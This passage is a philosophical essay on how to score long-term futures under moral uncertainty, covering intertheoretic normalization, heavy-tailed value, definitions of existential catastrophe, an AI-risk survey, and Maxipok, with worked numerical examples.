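| Bounded above only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The average score of common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533, so it just counts as mostly great.

But each view's unit is arbitrary, so multiplying every number in one row by ten would change the average but not that view's ranking of gambles. Giving extinction 0 and the best feasible future 1 in every row amounts to assuming that the difference between them matters equally on all three views. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this "an entirely arbitrary choice".

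The general formula makes the assumption explicit. Let *c* be the credence in a view, *f* the fraction it gives a future, and *s* its stake, meaning the difference in value between extinction and the benchmark on a scale common to all the views. The combined score is

Σ(*c* × *s* × *f*) / Σ(*c* × *s*).

The simple average is the special case in which every *s* is the same. If the unbounded view's stake were ten times as large as each of the others, common-sense utopia would score (0.001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/12, or about 0.13, even with the same credences and the same three fractions.

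### The objection from cosmology

Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe humanity could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this discovery to argue against equal stakes.

Suppose someone divides her credence equally between an unbounded and a bounded view, and must choose between two projects with known effects. Project A is better by 0.1 of the best feasible future on the unbounded view, while project B is better by 0.01 on the bounded view. If the stakes are equal on both views, she should choose A.

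She then learns that the reachable universe is a billion times larger than she thought. On the unbounded view, the best future is now a billion times better, so A's advantage shrinks to 10^−10 of that future's value. On the bounded view, the best future's value was already close to the limit and hardly changes. She should now choose B, even though both projects would do what they would have done before and she has no new reason to doubt the unbounded view.

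This is a strong objection to using the average for choices whose effects have a fixed size. It is weaker for projects such as preventing extinction, whose benefits would grow with the universe. It also doesn't show that the fractions are wrong, because on an unbounded view a small society does fall further short of the best in a larger universe. The mistake is to treat that shortfall as a reason to give the unbounded view less weight.

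### Other ways to set the stakes

Instead of assuming that the views agree about the difference between extinction and the best future, we could match them in several other ways:

- Worst to best: every view has the same total range of value.
- Worst to extinction: every view agrees on how much worse the worst future is than extinction.
- Variance: value is equally spread out on every view. This requires a prior, a probability distribution over outcomes that stays fixed as people learn more.
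- A shared reference: every view agrees on the difference between two specified outcomes. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of the actual world and the same world with one more stubbed toe.
- Pairwise matching: we look for something that each pair of views has in common.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider matching the views in pairs. They first compare the unbounded view with the one that has only an upper limit. These views make the same trade-offs among bad things, so it seems natural to treat the worst future as equally bad on both. The two bounded views make the same trade-offs among good futures, so it seems natural to give them the same stake in the difference between extinction and the best future. Together, these matches make the unbounded view's stake 10,000 times as large as that of either bounded view.

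The choice of method matters for decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare two options:

| Option | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

On the unbounded view, the upside-focused option is much better than the safer one, with an expected score of 0.6 against 0.05. On the view with both an upper and a lower limit, the safer option is better, by 0.77 to 0.6. On the view with only an upper limit, the safer option is better by far, at 0.77 to about −999, because the upside-focused option has a 10% chance of scoring −10,000, which outweighs everything else.

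The next table combines the views. The shared reference is the difference between extinction and common-sense utopia. The prior for variance assigns a 10% chance to the best future and 0.5% to the worst, and splits the rest equally between the other two outcomes.

| Method | Common-sense utopia | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | 0.53 | −333 |
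| Worst to extinction | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Worst to best | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Variance | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Shared reference | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Pairwise matching | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse's own calculations, which use somewhat different assumptions, also strongly favour safety when the views are scaled to agree on the difference in value between extinction and the best future, slightly favour it under variance normalisation, and strongly favour the upside under pairwise matching.

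Common-sense utopia counts as mostly great only in the first row. The two methods that start from the worst future divide the values of the view with only an upper limit by about 10,000, which almost removes that view's influence and lowers the utopia's score. Pairwise matching and the shared reference lower the score by giving the unbounded view most of the weight.

The cosmology objection applies to all three methods that use the best or worst feasible future, because learning the size of the universe changes how good or bad those futures are. A stubbed toe is a safer reference because it is equally painful however large the universe is.

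### Giving every theory an equal say

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a version of the worst-to-best method in which the best available option counts the same under every theory, and so does the worst available option. He compared it to an election in which every vote counts the same, however strongly the voters feel.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, reply that range is a poor measure of influence. In their example, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which every action is either permissible or terrible, and lying is terrible. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. If both theories have the same range, the lie is as wrong on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian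 one. She would have to tell the truth even if her credence in absolutism were one in 100 million.

Variance avoids much of this problem because it depends on all the options, not only the extremes. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a 2020 paper by MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, gives two arguments for normalizing by variance. First, a theory that rates every option the same can't affect any decision, so we could measure a theory's influence by its distance from such a theory. If we treat the values of the options as coordinates and measure distance in the ordinary way, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Second, under certain assumptions about ignorance, only normalizing by variance ensures that a small increase in credence in any theory improves decisions by the same amount,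 judged by that theory's own standards.

The distance argument depends on how we measure distance. If only the largest difference between coordinates counts, the argument supports Lockhart's range instead of variance. If we add up the absolute differences, it supports the average distance from the median. The paper favors variance because its authors think the most natural form of each argument leads to it.

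Theories can also be scaled either once, across all the decisions someone might face, or separately for each decision. Scaling them separately can lead to circular choices. Suppose you have 40% credence in a theory that ranks C above B above A, 30% in one that ranks A above C above B, and 30% in one that ranks B above A above C. When only two options are available, each theory counts only for the one it prefers, so you would choose B over A, C over B, and A over C.

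The paper prefers to scale each theory's values once. *Moral Uncertainty*, also written by MacAskill and Ord, tentatively prefers to scale them separately for each decision, partly because nobody knows where an option lies among all possible options. Scaling once makes more sense for a fraction of the best feasible future, because otherwise a future's score could change with the decision being made.

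Scaling once makes the result depend heavily on the prior. In the example above, if the prior chance of the worst future is 5% instead of 0.5%, the upside-focused option wins by 0.50 to 0.36. If the chance is 0.01%, that option scores about −1.1, worse than extinction. Its score falls even though it is no more likely to lead to dystopia. When the worst future is rarer in the prior, the view with only an upper limit has a smaller variance, so each unit of value on that view counts for more.

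### What heavy tails do to variance

*Moral Uncertainty* says one advantage of variance normalization is that it works for many theories on which value has no limit. But it works only if extreme values become rare quickly enough. For a Pareto distribution, the variance is finite only when the tail index is above 2. At 2 or below, dividing by an infinite standard deviation would make every finite difference zero, so the unbounded view would have no effect on the calculation.

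A physical limit on value makes the variance finite, but it can still be enormous. If the least valuable future is worth 1, the tail index is 1 and physics caps value at 10^22, the standard deviation is about 10^11. The benchmark at the 99.99th percentile is worth 10,000, only a ten-millionth of a standard deviation. On a bounded view where futures range evenly from 0 to 1, the benchmark is about 3.5 standard deviations above extinction. With equal credence in the two views, the bounded one would therefore determine almost all of the combined score. If common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on the bounded one, its combined score is about 0.8.

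If the tail index is 3 instead, the standard deviation is 0.87 and the benchmark is 21.5, or about 25 standard deviations. The combined score falls to about 0.10. MacAskill and Moorhouse say normalizing by variance gives the unbounded view a larger stake between extinction and the best future than either bounded view. With a percentile benchmark, this can be true for moderate tails but false for very heavy ones.

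When the tail index is 1, raising the cap a millionfold would also multiply the standard deviation by a thousand. The cosmology objection therefore returns in a milder form if we choose the prior after learning the size of the universe. A prior that ignores what we know about physics avoids this problem, but it would have to allow for much larger universes, and its variance might be infinite.

However, variance can also give extreme futures too much weight. Suppose the best future has a prior chance *p* and all others are worth nothing. The best future is then worth about 1/√*p* standard deviations, which is 100 when *p* is one in 10,000 and 10,000 when *p* is one in 100 million. Views with rarer and rarer best futures could dominate the average without limit. MacAskill and Assadi raise this problem for arguments from moral uncertainty, and say that a shared reference has it too.

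The average distance from the median is finite for any tail index above 1, so it could work for some distributions with infinite variance. It would not help with a tail index of 1 or below.

### Two older uses of shares

Economists have sometimes used shares of a maximum because a share doesn't depend on the unit. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky applied this idea to bargaining between two people. They started with the most each person could gain from any agreement that left the other no worse off than having no agreement. Their solution is the best agreement that gives both people the same share of their own maximum gains.

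Suppose advocates for two moral theories bargain over the future, and humanity goes extinct if they fail to agree. Future P scores 1 on the first theory and 0.2 on the second, while future Q scores 0.4 and 1. Q has the higher simple average, at 0.7 compared with 0.6 for P. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a gamble with a 57% chance of Q and a 43% chance of P. Its expected score is about 0.66 on both theories.

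Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that only their solution has all four of the following properties. It picks an outcome that can't be improved for both sides at once, treats the two sides alike, and doesn't depend on the units used for either side. It is also monotonic, meaning that if one side's opportunities improve while the other side's maximum stays the same, that side doesn't end up worse off. The mathematician John Nash's earlier solution has the first three properties but not the last.

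In exchange, Kalai and Smorodinsky gave up Nash's condition that removing an agreement that wouldn't have been chosen shouldn't change the solution. If no gamble could give Q more than a 70% chance, the 57% gamble would still be available, but Q's advocate would have a lower maximum, so the solution would move to a 45% chance of Q. The method also selects one agreement rather than scoring every future, so it can't provide the single measure our uncertain person wanted.

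Relative utilitarianism scales each person's values so that their worst alternative is 0 and their best is 1, then adds them up. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. In 1999, Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens proved that relative utilitarianism is the only method that satisfies weakened versions of those conditions.

The most important change is to Arrow's independence condition, which says that the ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens require only that removing a redundant option doesn't change the ranking of the others. An option is redundant if everyone considers it exactly as good as some gamble among the remaining options.

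Relative utilitarianism becomes the worst-to-best method when it is applied to theories instead of people. In Forethought's example, if the list of alternatives leaves out the worst feasible future, extinction is the worst alternative on all three views. Common-sense utopia then scores 0.53, which is better than a 45% chance of the best future. If we add the worst future to the list, common-sense utopia falls to 0.40 and the gamble becomes better, even though neither option could lead to the worst future. The worst future isn't redundant, however, because no gamble among the other alternatives is as bad.

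This trade-off is hard to avoid. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that a scaling method that respects unanimous judgements can be independent of irrelevant alternatives only if it follows a single theory.

Both results make most sense as ways of treating people fairly. *Moral Uncertainty* points out that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If a decision matters far more according to one theory than another, giving the theories equal influence could misrepresent what is at stake.

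### Should unbounded views count mainly in larger worlds?

In a footnote to their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a reason to give unbounded views less influence. Before learning any physics, someone with an unbounded view would care most about having influence in worlds where enormous value is possible, and could give up influence in worlds where less is possible to get it.

Suppose a small world and a large world are equally likely. On an unbounded view, the most attainable value is 1 in the small world and a million in the large one. On a bounded view, it is 1 in both. An advocate of each view starts with half of the influence in each world, and each view's value is proportional to its advocate's influence. They then agree that the bounded view's advocate will get all of the influence in the small world and the unbounded view's advocate will get 60% in the large one.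 Expected value rises from 0.5 to 0.7 on the bounded view and from about 250,000 to 300,000 on the unbounded view.

Such a deal could leave the unbounded view with little influence in our world if larger worlds, perhaps even infinite ones, were possible. But nobody has made this deal, and it isn't obvious why an imaginary agreement should bind someone who has to choose now. Its terms would also depend on how likely larger worlds seemed before anyone knew any physics. If there is no limit on how large a world could be, every finite world is small compared with others that could have existed, so the unbounded view might have little influence in any finite world.

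Even if the reply works, it doesn't justify the simple average. Under such a deal, discovering that the universe is larger than expected would increase the unbounded view's influence, whereas if we assume that the stakes between extinction and the best future are equal for every theory, the same discovery reduces that influence.

### Are the comparisons meaningless?

Some philosophers think that all or nearly all comparisons of this kind are meaningless. Broome says that each theory values changes in population in its own units, and that "those units may be incomparable with one another". If a theory consists only of a ranking of gambles, its unit is arbitrary, so it is meaningless to ask whether that unit is larger than another theory's.

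Matches that seem natural can also give one theory nearly all the influence. The philosopher Brian Hedden considers increasing the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. If one unit of total happiness counts as much as one unit of average happiness, you should do this unless you are more than 99.99999999% sure that only the average matters. Pairwise matching has a similar effect in Forethought's example. Someone who gave the unbounded view more than about 0.003% credence, and the view with two limits the rest, would prefer the upside-focused option.

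*Moral Uncertainty* replies that some comparisons are easy to understand. If two forms of utilitarianism agree about humans but only one gives moral weight to animals, it seems clear that saving a human life matters equally on both. People also understand the claim that Laura used to think stealing from large companies was a minor wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. An argument that makes every such claim meaningless probably proves too much. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* defends a position between these extremes, that we can compare theories that share strong enough principles.

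If the sceptics are right, 0.533 doesn't measure how good common-sense utopia is. A person could still choose a scale as a convention for making decisions, but Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that methods that avoid comparing theories, including variance, can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person has any credence in. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) use bargaining to defend dividing resources between projects in proportion to one's credence in the theories that recommend them. This approach doesn't require giving each future a combined score.

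Forethought's three views are better candidates for comparison than most, because all are utilitarian. But shared principles may not be enough to fix a common unit. *Moral Uncertainty* illustrates this with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose the value of a life is the square root of its length on the prioritarian theory and simply its length on the utilitarian one. A drug would give Annie and Betty, who are the same age, nine more years each. On both theories, saving both women is twice as good as saving one, so one might match the theories by treating saving one woman as equally valuable on each. The exchange rate then depends on the women's age. If they are 16, saving one adds √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian theory and 9 on the utilitarian one, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If they are 64, it equals about 17.

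The same difficulty affects bounded and unbounded views. On a bounded view with a halfway point of 0.25 common-sense utopias, the first common-sense utopia adds 0.8 and a second adds only about 0.09. On a linear view, each adds the same amount. Matching the views on the second common-sense utopia instead of the first would make the linear view's stake a ninth as large. The principles the two views share don't determine which match is correct.

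## Which decisions need the fraction, and what else could serve them?

Many decisions only require knowing how much each option would gain or lose, so people can make them without putting all moral theories on a common scale, or even identifying the best feasible future. Writers on the long-term future have used shares of value to define existential catastrophes, survey experts and set priorities, but these are often shares of something other than the best feasible future.

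### What does an existential catastrophe destroy?

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens premature extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, describe a case where it is unclear whether this definition applies. A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. People have the same reasons to prevent this as to prevent any other existential catastrophe, but if humanity does escape, the loss wasn't permanent.

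"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" proposes that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Suppose the future has an expected value of 100, and then a regime takes over the world. Life under the regime has no value, but there is a 1% chance that humanity will escape and recover everything. The takeover therefore cuts expected value from 100 to 1. If the regime later crushes the last resistance, expected value falls from 1 to 0. Each event destroys at least 99% of the remaining expected value, so both are existential catastrophes, although the takeover destroys 99 times as much.

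Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the opposite kind of event an existential eucatastrophe. An escape from the regime would be one, and they think the origin of life probably was too.

Greaves compares this definition with two others. One defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys much of the value the future would actually have had. On this definition, nobody can be sure at the time whether a takeover is an existential catastrophe, because the regime might not last. Trivial events can also qualify. For example, helping someone cross the road could change who is born later, and one of those people might become a permanent dictator. Greaves finds it a little strange to call the help a catastrophe, though she doesn't think this would lead anyone to act badly.

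The other definition of an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's potential. If potential means the value of the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape barely reduces it. Even extinction might not reduce it, since a random quantum fluctuation could in principle bring humanity back. Potential could instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as possible. But people fear permanent dictatorships because they don't expect humanity to act that well. Greaves concludes that "potential" makes most sense as another name for expected value.

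Her own formula measures losses against immediate extinction, so it doesn't depend on the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill's threshold for a near-zero future, 0.1 percentage points, does depend on that value.

Both approaches can apply the label "existential catastrophe" to a wonderful society, one far better than today's world. On a linear view, common-sense utopia scores about 10^−22. Locking it in so that nobody could ever leave the solar system would destroy almost all expected value and leave the future far below MacAskill's threshold.

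### A loss that nobody would notice

If value follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.05, the best 1 in 10,000 futures hold about 64% of all expected value. An event that ruled out those futures and changed nothing else would destroy more than half of all expected value, so it could count as an existential catastrophe. Yet there is a 99.99% chance that the future would have turned out the same without the event.

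With a tail index of 2, the same event would destroy only 1% of expected value. The tail index, which nobody can measure, therefore determines whether the event counts as an existential catastrophe or a minor setback.

A defender can answer that the concept is meant to draw attention to such losses. If most of the value lies in settling other galaxies, and humanity has only a small chance of doing so, losing that chance matters enormously even if billions of people go on living good lives on Earth. This answer is convincing when the chance is 1 in 100, but much less so when it is 1 in 10 billion, because it then relies on the same reasoning as fanaticism.

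The three definitions disagree about such cases:

| What a catastrophe destroys | Dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape | Loss of the best 1 in 10,000 futures |
|---|---|---|
| Actual value | A catastrophe unless humanity escapes | Almost certainly not a catastrophe |
| Expected value | A catastrophe | A catastrophe if the tail is heavy enough |
| Value of the best possible future | Not a catastrophe | A catastrophe if the remaining futures are much worse |

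Expected value can also fall because people learn bad news. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent, while its subjects still hope to overthrow it. When they discover the truth, their estimate of the future's value collapses, even though the discovery causes no loss. She would prefer to count only the losses that an event causes, which would make the takeover the catastrophe rather than the discovery.

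Heavy tails make this distinction more important. If physicists learned that the best use of resources was far less efficient than people had hoped, expected value could fall by 99% without anything having gone wrong.

### What does "drastically less" mean in a survey?

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. As Bensinger (2021) reports in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, he asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" for either of two reasons:

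- Humanity doesn't do enough technical AI safety research.
- AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended.

Forty-four people replied. The mean answers were about 30% for the first question and 40% for the second, and the medians were 20% and 30%. Answers varied widely. One person gave about 2% for both questions, and another gave 98% and 96%. Bensinger warned that people's views may have affected whether they replied.

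He did explain what "could have been" meant in the first question. Respondents were to imagine an otherwise similar world that made a huge effort on AI safety, for example with ten thousand top researchers working on it for 200 years, rather than a world that had somehow received a perfect program. The comparison was therefore with a plausible alternative, not the best feasible future.

But he didn't define "drastically". One respondent pointed out that the phrase could include a future that is far better than the present but could have been drastically better still, or it could mean only a future in which humanity destroys the world. They answered 20% to both questions as a compromise, and would have given a higher number for the first meaning and a lower one for the second.

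Readers later disagreed about the threshold too. Bensinger would have counted a loss of 10% of the future's value. Others thought most people would reserve the phrase for losing nearly everything, as Ord does when he writes about existential catastrophes. Bensinger replied that it would be odd to exclude a loss of 40%. He also thought the exact threshold mattered little if failures with advanced AI almost always meant losing 98% or more, though he agreed that stating a percentage would have been better.

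The threshold for "drastically" matters a lot for anyone who expects intermediate losses. Suppose a respondent sees a 20% chance of losing 99% of the value, a 30% chance of losing 40%, and a 50% chance of losing nothing. The right answer is 50% if "drastically" means at least a tenth, and 20% if it means at least half. Asking for the expected share lost, as one reader suggested, would avoid the threshold and give about 32%.

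Neither change would separate forecasts from moral views. Two respondents might agree on a 30% chance of a permanent common-sense utopia in our solar system. One with a linear view of value would call that utopia a drastic loss, while one who thinks value has a low limit might consider it only a fifth worse than the best attainable future. To learn what experts expect to happen, a survey could ask about outcomes that people can describe without evaluating them, such as extinction or a permanent world dictatorship. Readers could then apply their own values to the answers.

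Greaves considers defining existential catastrophe in purely descriptive terms, an idea that Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to her. She isn't convinced that it would help people who disagree about values, since they could agree on which events qualify but still disagree about how bad those events would be. That is a smaller problem for a survey of forecasts, which doesn't need to settle how bad the events would be.

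### Maxipok and the world government

Bostrom also proposed a rule of thumb for setting priorities, which he called Maxipok. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximize the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule doesn't distinguish between better and worse OK outcomes.

In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi give an example where this leads to the wrong choice. Small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but would also permanently limit cultural and moral diversity and tighten control over citizens, making the future 5% less valuable at all times.

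They split the effect of an action into two parts. Let S₀ be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe without the action and F₀ the average value of the future if humanity avoids one. Let S₁ and F₁ be the same quantities with the action. If a catastrophe is worth 0, the change in expected value is

(S₁ − S₀) × F₀ + S₁ × (F₁ − F₀).

They call the first term the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. With F₀ set to 1, the world government has an existential impact of 0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05. It therefore lowers expected value by 0.04, but anyone following Maxipok would create it. It would be worth creating only if the original risk were above 5%.

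This calculation doesn't need the best feasible future either. If surviving futures were worth a tenth of the best, the two impacts would be 0.001 and −0.005, and the decision would be the same.

### Are there only two kinds of future?

Maxipok would be a good rule if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, whatever anyone did. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories". If Dichotomy is true, a world government can change the odds of a good future but can't make all good futures 5% worse.

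MacAskill and Assadi accept, for the sake of argument, that differences in value within each of the two groups of futures are very small compared with the gap between the groups. For Maxipok to hold, those differences must also be small compared with the gap multiplied by the change in risk. If good futures ranged from 0.99 to 1, raising them all to 1 could be worth more than removing a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi's case against Maxipok is therefore slightly stronger than they claim.

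Heavy tails can make Dichotomy look true when it isn't. Suppose value ranges from 1 to 10^20, every order of magnitude is equally likely, and the benchmark is the maximum. About 90% of futures score below 0.01, so on an ordinary graph almost everything looks close to zero. But futures that score between 0.01 and 0.5 contain 49% of all expected value, almost as much as the 50% in mostly-great futures.

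Two possible reasons to believe in Dichotomy are that value has a low limit and that the best uses of resources are enormously better than others. Another is that good civilisations might keep improving until they are close to ideal. Bostrom suggested that many of them would "asymptote to the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi compare this to an object that comes close enough to a planet to fall into orbit or hit it. Similarly, any society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%.

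One argument for such convergence is that people's selfish wants are easier to satisfy than their moral ones. Suppose someone's satisfaction is 100 × ln(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is what they spend on themselves and *y* is what they spend on moral goals. Once *x* reaches 100, another unit spent on themselves adds less than a unit spent on moral goals, so they spend the rest of their wealth on moral goals. That is 90% of a wealth of 1,000 and 99.99% of a wealth of a million. If future people are rich enough, even those who care only a little about morality may devote nearly everything to it.

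But not every selfish want levels off. Some people might want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies. People who pursue moral goals may also be wrong about what is good, and fill the universe with temples to their god. A permanent dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. These objections make it hard to be confident that nearly every decent society will become near-best, though they don't rule out convergence.

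Even if many people did converge, they might have to share the universe with others, which could leave the future with an intermediate score such as 0.30. If value is linear in resources, shifting one more percentage point of all resources from waste to the best use would do about as much good as removing a 3% risk of extinction, but the shift is too small to count as preventing an existential catastrophe.

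MacAskill and Assadi also argue that uncertainty about Dichotomy counts against it. If you give equal credence to a two-peaked distribution and an evenly spread one, your combined distribution still gives substantial probability to futures in the middle. They admit that this argument is incomplete, because the two-peaked distribution could still dominate if its best futures were far more valuable. Whether they are depends on how we compare stakes across moral theories.

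### Which changes last?

Someone could defend Maxipok without Dichotomy by claiming that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects. The effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values might all fade over millions of years. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this supports a narrower rule of maximizing the chance that a civilisation descended from ours survives. Maxipok also aims to prevent permanent dictatorships, but on this view no dictatorship would be permanent.

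They doubt that extinction is the only outcome with lasting effects. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies for changes. Star systems may also be much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settles them first might keep them. They think permanent arrangements of some kind are at least as likely this century as extinction.

Instead of Maxipok, they suggest working on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change expected value by at least 0.1%. The world government easily qualifies. But because this threshold is a share of expected value, heavy tails can make it too easy to reach. With a tail index of 1.1, raising the combined probability of the best 1 in 10,000 futures from 0.01% to 0.010023% would be enough, and many ordinary decisions might do that without anyone knowing.

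### How much is missing?

The best feasible future is most useful for judging how much value humanity is on course to miss. In MacAskill's comparison, perfecting the futures in which humanity survives would gain 36 times as much value as removing the risk of catastrophe. He uses this to measure the problem's scale, and combines it with estimates of how neglected the problem is and how easy it is to make progress.

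The value assigned to the best future should cancel out when people multiply the gap between the average and best futures by the fraction of it that a project closes. Suppose surviving futures are worth 10 on average, the best is worth 100, and a project would raise the average to 11. The project closes 1/90 of the gap of 90, so the gain is 1. If the best future is worth 1,000 instead, the project closes 1/990 of a gap of 990, and the gain is still 1.

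It's easy to forget to adjust the share. MacAskill says that problems that seem at all tractable often differ in tractability by no more than a factor of about 100. Someone relying on that rule might leave their estimate of tractability unchanged when the benchmark rose from 100 to 1,000. The same project would then seem 11 times as good. When value is heavy-tailed and estimates of the best future vary by many orders of magnitude, this mistake could outweigh everything else in the comparison.

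Shulman raises a related worry in a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of their essay. If value is the product of many factors, it might be easy to make a future that scores 10^−10 ten times as good, but it would still score only 10^−9. Reducing the chance of disaster by only 1 in 100 million could do far more good in a world that was otherwise heading for the best future.

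MacAskill replies that it depends on how many factors there are. With 100, people will probably get many wrong whatever anyone does, but with five they might get them all right. He accepts Shulman's argument if the better prospects come from future people agreeing on good values, but rejects it if they come from a moral theory on which high scores are easy to reach, because the comparison would then assume the same amount is at stake on every theory.

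### Low scores and falling scores

Moorhouse's warning about a "missing mood" applies to all these uses. Common-sense utopia, for example, has about twelve times the present population. If each life in it were five times as good as a typical life now, it would be worth about 60 times as much as today's world over the same period. "Sixty times today's world" gives a much better idea of life there than "10^−22 of the best feasible future".

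A score can also fall because the best attainable value has risen. On a linear view, this would have happened after the billionfold change in cosmology that Forethought describes. Even if life on Earth had become ten times as good over the following century, its score would have fallen to a hundred-millionth of the earlier estimate. To see the improvement, people would have to use the same benchmark for both dates, much as economists use constant prices to compare incomes over time.

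### Six other measures

Several other measures avoid some of these problems, and each of them suits different decisions.

| Measure | What it needs | Effect of heavy tails | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over extinction, in units of today's world | Today's world must be better than extinction | The best futures get enormous numbers, but other futures keep theirs | Describing how good a future would be |
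| Difference in expected value | Probabilities and a value function, but no zero or benchmark | Rare outcomes can dominate it or leave it undefined | Choosing between actions |
| Chance of passing a fixed standard | Probabilities and a clear standard | None, because it ignores how far a future exceeds the standard | Safety targets and surveys |
| Percentile rank | Probabilities and a ranking of futures | Huge gaps in value become tiny gaps in rank | Judging how well things went, given what was likely |
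| Logarithmic scale | A natural zero and futures better than it | Huge ratios become manageable differences | Comparing estimates that differ by many orders of magnitude |
| Range of fractions | Several value functions, each with a benchmark | The range can run from almost 0 to almost 1 | Finding options that do well on every moral view |

Two plans show how much the choice of measure can matter. Plan A has an 80% chance of a future worth 100 times today's world and a 20% chance of extinction. Plan B has a 69.9% chance of the same future, a 0.1% chance of one worth a million times today's world, and a 30% chance of extinction. The percentile ranks assume that the worth of futures follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1 and a minimum equal to today's world, with extinction at rank 0. The range uses a linear view of value and a bounded one, on which a future worth *v* times today's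 world has a value of *v*/(*v* + 10). The million-fold future is the benchmark on both views.

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain over extinction, in today's worlds | 80 | 1,070 | B |
| Expected fraction on the linear view | 0.00008 | 0.00107 | B |
| Chance of at least 50 times today's world | 80% | 70% | A |
| Average percentile rank | 79 | 69 | A |
| Average of log₁₀(1 + *v*) | 1.60 | 1.41 | A |
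| Range of expected fractions | 0.00008 to 0.73 | 0.00107 to 0.64 | Depends on the view |

The first two rows always agree because dividing by the benchmark doesn't change any ranking. Anyone who accepts the value function and the probabilities can therefore choose between the plans by comparing their expected values, without referring to a best future. Plan B's expected value is higher by 990 times the value of today's world. Someone who thinks today's world is worse than extinction couldn't use its value as the unit, but they could use the value of common-sense utopia instead.

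Plan B's advantage comes entirely from its 0.1% chance of the million-fold future. That chance barely affects the next three measures, which makes them steadier but can mislead people who use them to choose between plans. Maxipok is itself a rule about passing a standard. Using a higher standard, as the chance of a mostly-great future does, can encourage reckless gambles. If the standard here were 1,000 times the value of today's world, Plan B would rank first despite its greater risk of extinction.

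Percentile ranks are useful when people agree about which futures are better but not about how much better. In the example, a future worth 100 is at the 99th percentile and one worth a million is at the 99.9999th. Averaging the ranks gives almost no weight to this difference in value, so the average would be a poor guide to risky choices for anyone who thinks the second future really is much better.

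On a logarithmic scale, raising the benchmark tenfold lowers every score by 1, so the distances between futures stay the same. People who disagree about the ceiling can still agree that one future is three orders of magnitude better than another. The average logarithm is also finite for a Pareto distribution with any tail index, even when expected value isn't. But going from 10^−10 to 10^−9 counts for as much as going from 0.1 to 1, which is what Shulman objects to. Extinction has a value of zero, which has no finite logarithm, so someone who ranked plans by their average logarithm would reject any risk of extinction, however small. Adding 1 to every value first, as in the table, avoids this, but the ranking can then depend on the unit used to measure value.

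The range of fractions shows that the choice between these plans depends on whether value has a low limit. Plan B is about 13 times as good on the linear view, while Plan A is slightly better on the bounded one. Someone unsure which view is right could look for a third plan that keeps the 80% chance of the good future and replaces some of the extinction risk with a small chance of the enormous one. That plan would beat Plan A on both views.
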